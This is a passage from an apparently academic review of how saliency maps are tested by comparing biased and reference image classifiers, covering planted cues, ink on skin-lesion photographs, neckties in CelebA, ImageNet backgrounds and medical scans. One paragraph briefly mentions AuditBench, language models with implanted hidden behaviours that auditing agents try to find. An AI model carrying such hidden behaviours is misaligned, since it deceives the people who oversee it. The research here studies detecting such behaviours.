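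For the printed numbers, integrated gradients reached 77% to 85% when up to half of the training images contained a number, but only 42% when all of them did. Denain and Steinhardt found this surprising. A likely reason is that the last network was trained only on images with numbers, so ordinary photographs were unusual for it too, and it was much less accurate on them.

An anomaly score also doesn't identify what is wrong with a network. All five methods flagged networks trained on noisy images or on pictures with altered textures, which are abnormal but have no context bias. The reference networks were also unusually alike. In practice, normal networks differ in architecture and training settings, which would increase the score's denominator and hide small anomalies. Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy in this way and consider a failure much more informative than a success.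 They add that a large new model may have no set of normal networks to compare it with, and that a useful audit would look for particular harmful behaviour instead of any deviation from older models.

### Comparisons that need less knowledge of the cue

More recent work looks for a middle way between labelled biased networks and a general search for anomalies. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* requires the auditor to suspect an attribute, such as the sex of the person in the picture, but not to know which pixels reveal it. It compares three networks: the one under suspicion, a reference network trained on balanced data and a network trained to predict the attribute itself. From each network's maps, the method ranks the regions of the image by importance. It then removes from the first and third rankings whatever the reference network's ranking can predict, and correlates what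 remains:

$$\rho=\operatorname{Corr}\big(e_{\text{test}},\,e_{\text{attribute}}\big)$$

A high correlation means that the suspected network differs from the reference in the same regions as the network that predicts the attribute. In one experiment, the training data for recognising blond hair contained 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The correlation was 0.96 or 0.97 for ResNet50 and about 0.85 for another architecture. It fell as the training data became more balanced.

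A simple classifier could predict the person's sex almost perfectly from the internal features of the biased ResNet50, and nearly as well from those of the reference network. Finding this cue in a network's features therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

The method's permutation test shuffles the regions of the image, and its confidence intervals come from resampling images. Neither measures the variation between training runs, so only repeating the training with other seeds can show that the correlation is stable, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* reports it is. The permutation test may also exaggerate certainty, because it treats at least 64 regions as interchangeable while Grad-CAM's map on ResNet50 has only 49 cells. Another problem, which *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises, is that adding up maps over a whole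 dataset assumes the cue is in roughly the same place in every image.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a graded series like Yang and Kim's, in which the share of training images containing a planted cue is set at 11 levels from 0% to 100%. As the cue becomes more common, the importance a good method assigns to the real features should fall along with the network's accuracy on clean images. For the paper's own method, the correlation between the two was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. A graded series can be used to test whether explanations follow the strength of a bias, which is not possible with only two groups of networks.

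*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) still compares just two networks. It added coughs to recordings used for recognising emotions. The explanations for the network trained on these recordings scored 0.92 for locating the coughs, where 1 is perfect. In an example recording, the explanation for the reference network also gave the cough some importance, perhaps because its training data contained very few coughs. Several reference networks would show whether this is typical or specific to one training run.

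Researchers have also planted faults in language models to test the auditor, which Denain and Steinhardt call counterauditing. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours and measures how well an AI agent uncovers them with different tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the agent, which resembles the gap between what Cardozo and colleagues' classifier found in the maps and what people could use. Success also depended strongly on how the developers had implanted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help find implanted behaviours would help equally with those that arise naturally.

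## Medical images and photographs whose bias was not planted

Researchers cannot be certain which networks rely on a cue that they did not plant themselves. A natural cue usually appears in every class, but more often in some than in others, and a second dataset without it may not exist. Researchers have therefore compared networks whose training data differed in how strongly the cue was correlated with a class, although even the less biased network may use the cue.

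### Ink on photographs of skin lesions

Doctors mark the site of a skin biopsy with ink, so many photographs of skin lesions contain ink. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, tested whether saliency maps show that a diagnostic network relies on these marks. They had 12,563 photographs of lesions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, and trained the same architecture, DenseNet-121, on different selections from them. The table gives the share of photographs with ink:

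| Diagnosis | All photographs | Resampled set | Ink-only set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 58% | 66% | 100% |
| Mole (nevus) | 48% | 66% | 100% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% | 66% | 100% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% | 66% | 100% |
| Actinic keratosis | 76% | 66% | 100% |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 58% | 66% | 100% |
| Other | 66% | 66% | 100% |

For the resampled set, Pfau and colleagues took all 8,319 photographs with ink and added half as many without ink from each class. Two thirds of every class then have ink, and for every diagnosis $c$

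$$P(c\mid\text{ink})=P(c\mid\text{no ink})$$

The procedure cannot have worked exactly as described, because it calls for 38 photographs of actinic keratosis without ink, and only 24 of the 100 available have none. Some images may have been used twice. Networks trained on the resampled and ink-only sets serve as references. Both sets contain plenty of ink, so unfamiliarity with ink can't explain how it appears in these networks' saliency maps.

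To measure saliency on the ink, Pfau and colleagues trained another network to outline the marks. They averaged the saliency over the ink pixels of each image, as Yang and Kim did for pasted objects, and then averaged the results over the validation images to get what they call global saliency. The maps of two networks can have different scales, so before averaging they subtracted the mean of all pixel values in a network's maps and divided by the standard deviation. As an alternative that does not depend on scale, they counted how many of the 2% most salient pixels in an image were ink.

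The comparison is of ink's saliency between classes. If ink is unrelated to the diagnosis, there is no obvious reason for it to matter more for one diagnosis than for another. In the network trained on all photographs, ink received more saliency for melanoma than for most other classes. Resampling reduced the variance between classes from 0.007 to 0.003, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). With only seven classes, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

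The result also depended on how Pfau and colleagues combined the maps. Grad-CAM showed the bias in both the average saliency of the ink and the count of top pixels. A variant of gradient × input showed it only in the average saliency, and they could not explain why.

Pfau and colleagues infer from the maps that the network treats ink as evidence for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. This is odd, because photographs of both contain ink less often than average. They balanced the seven classes by showing the network rare ones more often. With the classes equally common, 13% of the photographs with ink show melanoma, compared with 17% of those without. A network that had learned these frequencies would treat ink as weak evidence against melanoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the network may confuse ink with dark skin pigment, but they had not tested this. If they are right, the error comes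 from the ink's appearance, and making ink equally common in every class removes only part of the cause.

As further support, they tested how accuracy changed as they included images with more and more saliency on the ink. Accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match) and fell for the other classes (−0.89). This would be expected if ink pushed predictions towards those two diagnoses, but it could also happen if the ink had no effect. Each map is computed for the class the network predicted. If maps for "melanoma" emphasise ink for any reason, images with high saliency on the ink will mostly be those the network called melanoma, which is correct for melanomas and wrong for everything else.

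### When saliency on the ink falls but the bias remains

Pfau and colleagues warn that the resampled network may still be biased in a way its saliency maps no longer show. Their scaling, which divides saliency values by their standard deviation, could have this effect. Suppose ink adds 0.10 to the class score in both networks, but the resampled network responds more strongly to the lesion, which doubles the standard deviation of its saliency values. The ink's scaled saliency would then be only about half as high in the resampled network, although removing the ink would change the score by the same amount in both.

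Another limitation is that resampling equalises only the ink. The photographs came from three existing collections and the researchers' own institution. If one source used more ink and also had different lighting, a network could learn the lighting as a clue to the diagnosis, and measuring saliency on the ink would not reveal this.

Pfau and colleagues used a behavioural check to test whether the network still uses the ink. They replaced everything else in the image, including the lesion, with a flat colour. The network trained on all photographs kept its original prediction for 52% of the images. The resampled network changed its prediction to "Other" for 79%, so it kept at most 21%. They regard "Other" as a reasonable answer when no lesion is visible.

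This is better evidence than the maps that resampling reduced the bias, but it isn't conclusive. A few ink strokes on a flat background are unlike anything in the training data. If a network gave all such pictures the same label, its prediction would stay the same for every image it had originally given that label, whether or not it used ink. Removing the ink and leaving the lesion avoids some of this difficulty. Pfau and colleagues mention an earlier dermatology study that did this by cropping out the ink. If cropping hardly changed the resampled network's predictions, its low saliency on ink would be accurate.

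Overall performance suggests that the bias was modest to begin with. The following scores measure how reliably a network ranks images of a diagnosis above other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Training set | All test images | With ink | Without ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.757 | 0.744 | 0.773 |
| Resampled | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Ink only | 0.753 | 0.755 | 0.763 |

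The gap between images with and without ink almost disappears after resampling, but it was only 0.029 before, and the two groups of images show different lesions. By comparison, Adebayo and colleagues included a network in their tests as biased only if adding the cue changed more than 85% of the eligible predictions. With a bias this weak, a small change in the maps may be all we should expect from an accurate saliency method.

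### Smiles and neckties before and after debiasing

Another way to obtain a less biased network is to correct a biased one. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) did this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise smiles, applied several debiasing methods and compared its saliency maps before and after. The suspected cue was a necktie in one experiment and a hat in the other.

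Neckties and hats occur naturally in these photographs, but Sztukiewicz and colleagues strengthened their relationship with smiling by leaving out some images. They varied the correlation $\varphi$ from 0 to 0.8. If half the people smile and half wear a necktie, a correlation of 0.8 means that 90% of those with neckties have the same label. The data used for debiasing had the same correlation as the training data, but the test data were balanced.

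They measured bias in the predictions by the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between people with and without a necktie:

$$\max\big(|\text{TPR}_1-\text{TPR}_0|,\;|\text{FPR}_1-\text{FPR}_0|\big)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of smiles that the network detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsmiling faces that it labels as smiling. If the network detects 90% of smiles on people wearing neckties and 70% on people without them, and its FPRs for the two groups are 10% and 15%, the difference is 0.20, the larger of the two gaps. A difference of zero would mean that both rates are the same with and without a necktie.

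For the maps, Sztukiewicz and colleagues drew a rectangle $R$ roughly where a necktie would be. One of their measures is the share of all saliency inside it, which is the relevance mass accuracy of Arras and colleagues under another name. Two others compare the map before debiasing, $M^{b}$, with the map after it, $M^{d}$:

$$\text{ADR}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\big(M^{b}_i-M^{d}_i\big),\qquad \text{DIF}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\mathbf{1}\big[M^{d}_i<M^{b}_i\big]$$

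ADR is the average drop in saliency inside the rectangle, and DIF is the share of its pixels where saliency fell. A fourth measure is whether the average drop over many images is statistically significant at the 1% level.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of maps. Suppose debiasing makes the network less confident and halves every value in the map. ADR is then positive and DIF is 1, which looks like a success, but the rectangle's share of the saliency is unchanged. This could easily happen with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the two saliency methods used, because LRP divides up the class score.

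Negative saliency values also cause a problem for ADR. The original network tended to treat a necktie as evidence against "smiling", so the necktie's saliency was positive for unsmiling people and negative for smiling ones. If debiasing removes this influence for a smiling face, the saliency rises from, say, −2 to 0. ADR computed on signed values is then −2, as if the network now relied on the necktie more.

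Most debiasing methods reduced the equalized odds difference, a measure of unfairness, and those that changed the network itself generally reduced saliency on the necktie too. The results for hats and for integrated gradients led to the same conclusions. Some methods were designed only to make a network fairer, and others only to remove an unwanted concept from its internal activations, but both kinds tended to do both.

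However, saliency and fairness did not change by corresponding amounts. The method that gave the fairest predictions, which trains the network further against an opponent trained to infer the protected attribute, reduced saliency on the necktie only modestly in the averaged maps. The concept-removal methods changed the maps most, and one of them almost eliminated saliency on the necktie in three of the four groups of images. But these methods were not the fairest, and they lowered accuracy. Sztukiewicz and colleagues present the results as charts and do not calculate a correlation between saliency and fairness. Accuracy in the necktie experiment ranged from roughly 75% to 90%, and the equalized odds difference was at most about 0.5.

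One debiasing method changes only the score above which a face counts as smiling. This can make the error rates more equal, but it leaves the network, and therefore the maps, unchanged. Someone who compared only the maps would correctly conclude that the network relies on the same things as before, but would miss the change in how fairly the whole system treats people.

A network and its debiased version come from the same training run, so they have fewer accidental differences than two separately trained networks. But debiasing involves additional training, which can change the saliency maps for reasons unrelated to the necktie. Comparing the original networks trained at $\varphi=0$ and $\varphi=0.8$ would be closer to the two-network comparison with a planted cue, since neckties carry no information about smiling at $\varphi=0$. Sztukiewicz and colleagues trained such networks but focus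 on the effect of debiasing.

### Networks with more or less training data

In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared existing image classifiers, with nothing corrected or resampled, by measuring the share of saliency that fell on the context. This share is 1 minus the relevance mass accuracy, computed with the object's outline instead of a box.

Adhikari and colleagues used two sets of photographs derived from ImageNet. The first, ImageNet-9, groups 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones and includes versions in which the object appears on a black background or on the background of another photograph. They selected 3,602 of its images, all with more than 30% background. They created the second set, ImageNet-CS, by adding fog, snow, blur, noise or pixelation to the background alone, and used 10,149 of its images.

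Replacing the background reduced accuracy much more than degrading it did. An ordinary ResNet50 lost an average of 10.0 points when the background was replaced and 2.5 points when it was degraded. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-9 in per cent. The last column is the loss when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Both versions involve pasting, so this column isolates the effect of the background's content.

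| Network | Original | Black background | Background from same class | Background from random class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.9 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 5.8 |
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-9 | 95.8 | 84.5 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 14.5 |
| ResNet101 | 96.9 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| Vision transformer | 96.5 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 5.6 |

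The ResNet50 trained only on ImageNet-9 relied on backgrounds more than the one trained on the larger dataset, and the saliency maps reflected this. With Score-CAM, the context's share of the saliency in every version of the images was above 60% for the network trained on less data and below 40% for the other. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that training on more data reduces a network's dependence on context.

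But these two networks differ in more than the amount of data. The ordinary ResNet50 learned to distinguish 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. The background helps little in telling breeds apart, so the network has to use features of the dog itself. The other network had only nine broad classes, and water in the background may be enough to tell a fish from a dog. The number of classes could therefore account for the difference even if both networks had been trained on the same number of images. Their training settings may also have differed, and there was only one network of each kind.

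EfficientNet doesn't fit the conclusion either. It was first trained on an even larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, yet it lost 15.0 points on average when the background changed, about as much as the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet-9 (14.9). This shows that more training data does not guarantee less reliance on the background, but it does not refute an effect of dataset size, because EfficientNet also has a different architecture. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture on random subsets of the same nine classes, with several networks for each subset size.

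The black backgrounds contain no scene to recognise, but more than 30% of the saliency still fell on them. For the ordinary ResNet50, the share was between 30% and 40%. Replacing the black with noise or a uniform colour made little difference. Adhikari and colleagues regard this as a general fault of saliency methods. A similar share on a normal photograph is therefore not evidence that the ResNet50 used the scene.

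The network trained on ImageNet-9 placed over 60% of its saliency on the black background, so the difference between the two networks persists when there is no context to use. Part of this difference may come from maps that spread further beyond the object's edge. Some saliency on black may also be accurate, because the lower accuracy shows that the black itself changes predictions. A more informative measure would subtract the share of saliency on a black background from the share on a normal one for each network.

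The context's share was roughly 20% higher for misclassified images in ImageNet-9 and 10% higher in ImageNet-CS. For correctly classified images, it was nearly the same whether the background was original or came from another class. A user therefore could not tell from this share whether the background had supported or contradicted the prediction.

### Reference networks for medical scans

For medical images, researchers have trained reference networks on data balanced as far as possible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* did this for chest X-rays and brain scans, and also for portraits. The biased X-ray network learned to detect fluid around the lungs from 4,975 women with fluid and 4,975 men without it, plus 25 women without fluid and 25 men with it. With ResNet50, its saliency maps had a correlation of at least 0.90 with those of a network trained to recognise the patient's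 sex, after allowing for the balanced network's maps. For detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, the correlation was 0.89.

There were too few brain scans to make the biased and balanced training sets the same size. The researchers also do not assume that the balanced networks are free of bias. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, which continues this work, shows why that caution is necessary. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the patient or image groups on which each network did best and worst:

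| Task and suspected cue | ResNet50, biased | ResNet50, balanced | Transformer, biased | Transformer, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, sex | 41 | 12 | 37 | 10 |
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue, medical centre | 40 | 28 | 32 | 11 |
| Melanoma, source of the photograph | 25 | 11 | 38 | 14 |

For tumours, the balanced ResNet50 still had a gap of 28 points. It may use traces of the medical centre, or tissue from some centres may be harder to classify. If the balanced network is biased, the comparison will underestimate the bias of the other network, because the method discards whatever this reference network's map can predict. Two networks that relied on the same stain colour in the same regions would appear unbiased.

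Acting on the maps gives some indication of whether they mark the right places. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* weakened the network's internal features in regions that the maps associated with sex or gender and strengthened those associated with the task. The following figures are accuracies for the worst-performing group, in per cent:

| Images and network | Unchanged | Weighted by the maps | Weighted by shuffled maps |
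|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, ResNet50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| Portraits, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

For portraits, this is good evidence that the maps located regions the biased networks relied on. For X-rays, the improvement was small or absent. The researchers suggest that the location of fluid varies between patients, so one map for the whole dataset cannot select the right region for everyone.

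*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* computes a map for each image and groups images with similar patterns. Covering the regions most associated with the cue narrowed the accuracy gap on X-rays but widened it for lymph-node tissue. If those regions contained only the cue, covering them should have narrowed the gap there too. The maps may have marked the wrong places, or the cue and the tumour may occupy the same tissue. The covered patches may also have confused the networks.

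### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and processes the tokens together. Few studies have compared biased and less biased transformers. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* used a version of LRP adapted to transformers and found patterns similar to those for convolutional networks. In the later work, the transformer's maps for chest X-rays were often easier to interpret than ResNet50's. They highlighted the breast shadow and the area below the lungs for sex, and the lungs for the diagnosis. But the two architectures' maps came from different saliency methods, so the clearer maps may not be due to the transformer.

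Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use a property of transformers that avoids a common problem of perturbation methods. A transformer can process an image with a token missing, so there is no need to paint over the patch with an artificial colour. They remove each of the 196 tokens in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class falls:

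$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}$$

They then divide the average of these values outside the object's box by the average inside it, and the maximum outside by the maximum inside. They take a ratio above 1 as a sign that the network relies on something other than the object.

The two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 40 tokens lie inside the box, with an average effect of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. Of the 156 tokens outside, one contains a watermark and has an effect of 0.30, and the others have no effect. The average outside is 0.0019, so the ratio of averages is 0.19, too low to indicate a problem, but the ratio of maxima is 6. For a small cue, the maximum is clearly the better measure. But neither would work well for a large watermark spread over several tokens, because removing one token leaves the rest of the watermark in place. Google PAIR's small covering squares failed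 for the same reason.

Kang and colleagues applied their method to transformers that had the same architecture but were trained either with labels (supervised) or with a signal derived from the images themselves (self-supervised). They report that the training method substantially affected how much the networks relied on cues outside the object. Unlike Adhikari and colleagues, who compared different architectures, they held the architecture constant. However, changing the training method changes much about a network besides its reliance on these cues, and none of these transformers is known to be unbiased.

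There is even less evidence for vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They focused on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network may appear to diagnose a collapsed lung when it has only detected the drain.

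They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal features at 17 points and observed where the predictions became confident. They used no saliency maps and had no less biased model for comparison. They tested the diagnosis of collapsed lungs on two datasets, only one of which had labels for drains. On the dataset with drain labels, confidence rose in the late layers, where earlier experiments with planted red squares had found small, local cues. On the other dataset, it rose in the early layers, which may reflect differences between X-ray machines instead. The late rise is only indirect evidence of reliance on drains, because a network may also recognise the collapsed lung itself in its late layers. On the dataset with drain labels, the final classifier scored only slightly higher on images with drains (0.840) than on those without (0.812), measured on the same scale as the scores for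 skin lesions.

An unbiased reference model would be hard to build. MedCLIP learned from four collections of medical images, and balancing them would require knowing which images contain a drain. In the test data, the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from a network. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found that three showed a drain despite being labelled as having none. If such errors are common, a dataset balanced using the labels could still contain a link between drains and collapsed lungs, and a reference model trained on it would be biased.

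## What the comparison assumes

When ink or neckties occur naturally in training photographs, nobody knows for certain which networks rely on them. Planting the cue removes much of this doubt. Even then, a difference between the maps of a biased and a reference network is evidence about the saliency method only under certain conditions:

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The biased network has learned the cue | An accurate map leaves the cue unmarked and counts as a miss |
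| The reference network does not respond to the cue | An accurate map marks the cue and counts as a false alarm |
| The two networks differ in little else | The maps differ for reasons unrelated to the cue |
| The cue occupies a region that a map can mark | No heatmap can single out the cue |
| The evaluator knows what a correct map looks like | Accurate maps can score worse than inaccurate ones |

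### What each network has learned

Experimenters control the training data, but they must use a network's predictions to find out whether it learned the cue. Yang and Kim, and Schaaf and colleagues, measured how much accuracy falls without the cue, which shows whether a network needs it. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues shows whether the cue can override the object. The unbiased test images of Hoyer and colleagues partly test both, because the planted texture is usually missing behind the biased digit and sometimes appears behind another digit.

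These checks can disagree. Suppose a network recognises an apple by either the fruit or the apple tree behind it. Removing the tree suggests that the network is unbiased, because it still recognises an apple on a plate. But it may call a peach in front of an apple tree an apple, and only the check that adds the tree to images of other objects reveals this bias.

It is harder to show that a reference network does not respond to the cue. Adebayo and colleagues use the strictest test, requiring a low spurious score for every class and all three of their cues. But this score counts only changed predictions. A cue such as a tag could slightly raise the network's output for one class in every image without changing any prediction. If the reference network's saliency map then marks the tag faintly, the map is accurate, but the evaluator will count it as a false alarm.

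### Pretraining on ImageNet

A reference network may have learned about the cue before the experiment began. Yang and Kim started with a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and retrained all its layers. Schaaf and colleagues also started with ImageNet weights, but kept the first 70 layers of EfficientNet and the first 26 of MobileNet fixed. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog and several kinds of ball, so these networks had already been trained on images of both cues.

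Suppose a ball adds 0.3 to the score for "cat" in the reference network because of pretraining, and 0.5 in the biased network. Accurate maps would give the ball 0.3 and 0.5. An evaluator who assumed that the reference network ignored balls would call the 0.3 a false alarm. The difference between the maps, 0.2, would also be less than half of the biased network's reliance on the ball.

The risk is probably smaller in Yang and Kim's experiment. Their reference network's training data included dogs in every scene class, so any response to dogs that disturbed its predictions would have increased the training error. Schaaf and colleagues trained their reference networks on pictures without added balls, so training would have done little to remove a response to balls. All the networks in both studies were pretrained, so neither study can show how large the effect is.

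Pretraining can't explain every flaw in a reference network. The reference EfficientNet for fruit was 8 points less accurate when the apples were on apple trees. If it had learned from ImageNet to associate trees with apples, the trees should have raised its accuracy. Apples may be harder to pick out among leaves.

Shared starting weights also make differences between the networks easier to locate. When the early layers stay fixed, both networks process the picture identically through those layers, so any difference must arise in the later ones. Training from scratch would remove the influence of ImageNet but allow more accidental differences.

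### What else changes with the background

Tying a class to one background also makes that class's training images less varied. In Hoyer and colleagues' unbiased data, either half of the background can have any of 25 textures, giving 625 combinations. A biased digit always has the planted texture in one half, so it has at most 49 combinations. Schaaf and colleagues had about 360 training pictures of apples. In the biased version, all of them showed apple trees, while the reference version also included apples on backgrounds such as plates and desks.

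A network trained only on apples in trees may miss an apple on a plate because it hasn't learned to separate the apple from the plate, even if it never used the tree as evidence. Its accuracy would fall without the tree and its saliency might spread beyond the fruit, much as if it relied on the tree. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the biased networks seem to have missed nearly all the apples on other backgrounds, and unfamiliar surroundings alone would more likely cause occasional errors.

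Yang and Kim's series of scene classifiers separates the two explanations. Every network was trained on bamboo forests that all had dogs, and the networks differed only in how many other classes had dogs. The reference network, trained with dogs in every class, therefore had as little variety in its bamboo forests as the most biased network, trained with dogs only in bamboo forests. Without the dog, the reference network lost 2 points of accuracy and the most biased network lost 19, so lack of variety alone evidently did little harm here.

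The same control would work for fruit. One could train a third network with all five fruits on apple trees, so that the trees carried no information about the class. If this network recognised apples on plates, the biased networks' failures would be due to their use of the tree.

Adding a small cue to an otherwise unchanged picture avoids the problem. Schaaf and colleagues put the ball in a random position where it did not overlap the cat, so the cats were as varied and visible as before. But only one of the two networks has seen such balls in training, and novelty itself can attract saliency, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks.

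Yang and Kim's object and scene classifiers have the most closely matched training data, because both learned from the same images and only the labels differed. But the networks perform different tasks, so their saliency maps may differ in many ways besides the saliency of the object. Even two networks trained on the same images and labels would differ somewhat because of random variation between training runs.

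### Cues that a heatmap can mark

A heatmap can easily mark a tag because the letters occupy a small rectangle, and a network that uses the tag must rely on the pixels there.

Blur also changes a known region, the background, but the information about it is not spread evenly over that region. A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Applied to a row of pixels that crosses an edge, it gives

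$$0,\;0,\;0,\;9,\;9,\;9 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0,\;0,\;3,\;6,\;9,\;9$$

The blur changes only the two pixels at the edge. Away from edges, a network could recognise the blur only if the original picture had grain to smooth away. On the mostly uniform background of a hand X-ray, an accurate map might mark a few softened edges and leave the rest black. That map would score poorly against an expected map that covers the entire background. The low scores for blur may therefore be partly due to a ground truth that marks too large an area.

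The comparison works even less well when the cue is a colour tint over the whole picture. Every pixel then belongs to the cue, so every map, even a random one, has 100% of its saliency on the cue. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. Studying this kind of bias would require dividing the image by property, as Clark and colleagues did with hue, lightness and saturation.

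### When the object and the context are each enough

The hardest condition to meet is that the evaluator must know what a correct map looks like. A network might recognise a nine by either its shape or the texture behind it. Let $o$ be the evidence from the object, $c$ the evidence from the context, and the score for "nine"

$$S=\max(o,c)$$

For a nine on its usual texture, the digit and texture terms are both 1, so the score is 1. Removing the texture leaves the score at $\max(1,0)=1$.

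Grid Saliency, the method of Hoyer and colleagues, keeps the object and looks for the least context that preserves the score. To simplify, let a single number $m$ between 0 and 1 say how much of the texture the mask restores, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty for marking it. The search then minimises

$$\lambda m+\max\big(1-\max(1,m),\,0\big)=\lambda m$$

The minimum is at $m=0$, an empty map. This is the correct result for what the method measures, because the network needs no context to recognise this nine.

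The network is still biased. Suppose the texture appears behind a four, which provides no evidence for "nine". The score for "nine" is then $\max(0,1)=1$, so if the score for "four" is 0.8, the network labels the four as a nine. Grid Saliency would expose the error on this image. The expression for the label "nine" becomes $\lambda m+1-m$, which is smallest at $m=1$ as long as $\lambda$ is below 1, so the map marks the texture. An evaluator who looked only at images of nines would miss this error.

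Hoyer and colleagues' networks segmented the biased digit less well without its texture, so they needed the texture at least some of the time. Yang and Kim's most biased scene classifier comes closer to the pure case, because it recognised most bamboo forests without the dog. The scene alone was enough for these images, so a search for the least context needed would leave the dog out of their maps.

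A ground truth that credits only the cue, which Adebayo and colleagues use, fails for this network in the opposite way. The network would easily qualify as biased under their rule, because adding the cue to images of other classes changes the prediction whenever the competing score is below 1. They would then expect a map that gives everything to the cue and nothing to the object. But $\max(o,c)$ treats the two alike. Reasonable measures of importance give the following values when both are present:

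| Measure | Object | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when only this part is removed | 0 | 0 |
| Score when only this part is present | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value (average gain over both orders of adding the parts) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, if the object's evidence is 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Ground truth that credits only the cue | 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives the object the whole score because the object's evidence is slightly larger at every step from the baseline to the image. If the context had the 1.01 instead, it would receive the whole score. A tiny difference between two images could thus move all the saliency from the digit to the texture, even if the method made no error and the network stayed the same.

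None of the first four rows matches the last. A map that divided the saliency equally would score lower because it assigned some to the object. A method that highlighted every striking texture would get a full score, regardless of what the network computed.

The disagreement disappears for the four on the nine's texture. The four provides no evidence for "nine", so every row gives 0 to the object and 1 to the context. The map that Adebayo and colleagues expect is therefore much safer to assume for a tagged hand from another age group than for a tagged pre-puberty hand, whose bones may also support the prediction.

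Yang and Kim do not assume that there is one correct map. They object to tests that delete the most important pixels because such tests assume a unique set of important features, when several sets may each be sufficient. Their comparison assumes only that the object matters more to one network than to the other. This assumption is weaker, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If we compare the network above with a reference network whose score is $o$, removing the texture changes neither score on a nine, so Grid Saliency returns two empty maps and their difference is zero. Yang and Kim's behavioural check would not detect the bias either, because the biased network loses no accuracy without the cue.

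### Networks with random weights

One can also test a saliency method without knowing the correct map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map useful for finding faults in a network must at least depend on what the network has learned. They replace the learned weights with random ones and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, the method fails the check.

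They replaced the weights in stages, from the layer nearest the output down to the one nearest the image. They also tested replacing one layer at a time. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the full sequence had 17 stages. At each stage, they compared the new map with the original using SSIM and the rank correlation of the pixels, among other measures.

The maps from the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when no learned weights remained. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately.

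Multiplication by the pixel values explains much of this. Suppose a linear network receives four pixels with the values 0, 0, 5 and 5, where the zeros are background. If the learned weights are 1, 2, 3 and 1, integrated gradients with a black baseline returns 0, 0, 15 and 5. With random weights of −2, 1, −1 and 2, it returns 0, 0, −5 and 10. The signs and sizes differ, but both maps are zero on the background and nonzero on the object, so someone who displayed only absolute values could easily mistake the random network's map for a sensible one.

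Random weights can also produce edges in a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues show this for a network with one convolutional layer, in which the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state and the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the network has learned nothing. This is one way a sharp-edged tag can stand out in a reference network's map.

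A second check compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it has to memorise image by image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues trained the second network until it reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training images, although its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for the two networks, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence for the network trained on shuffled labels.

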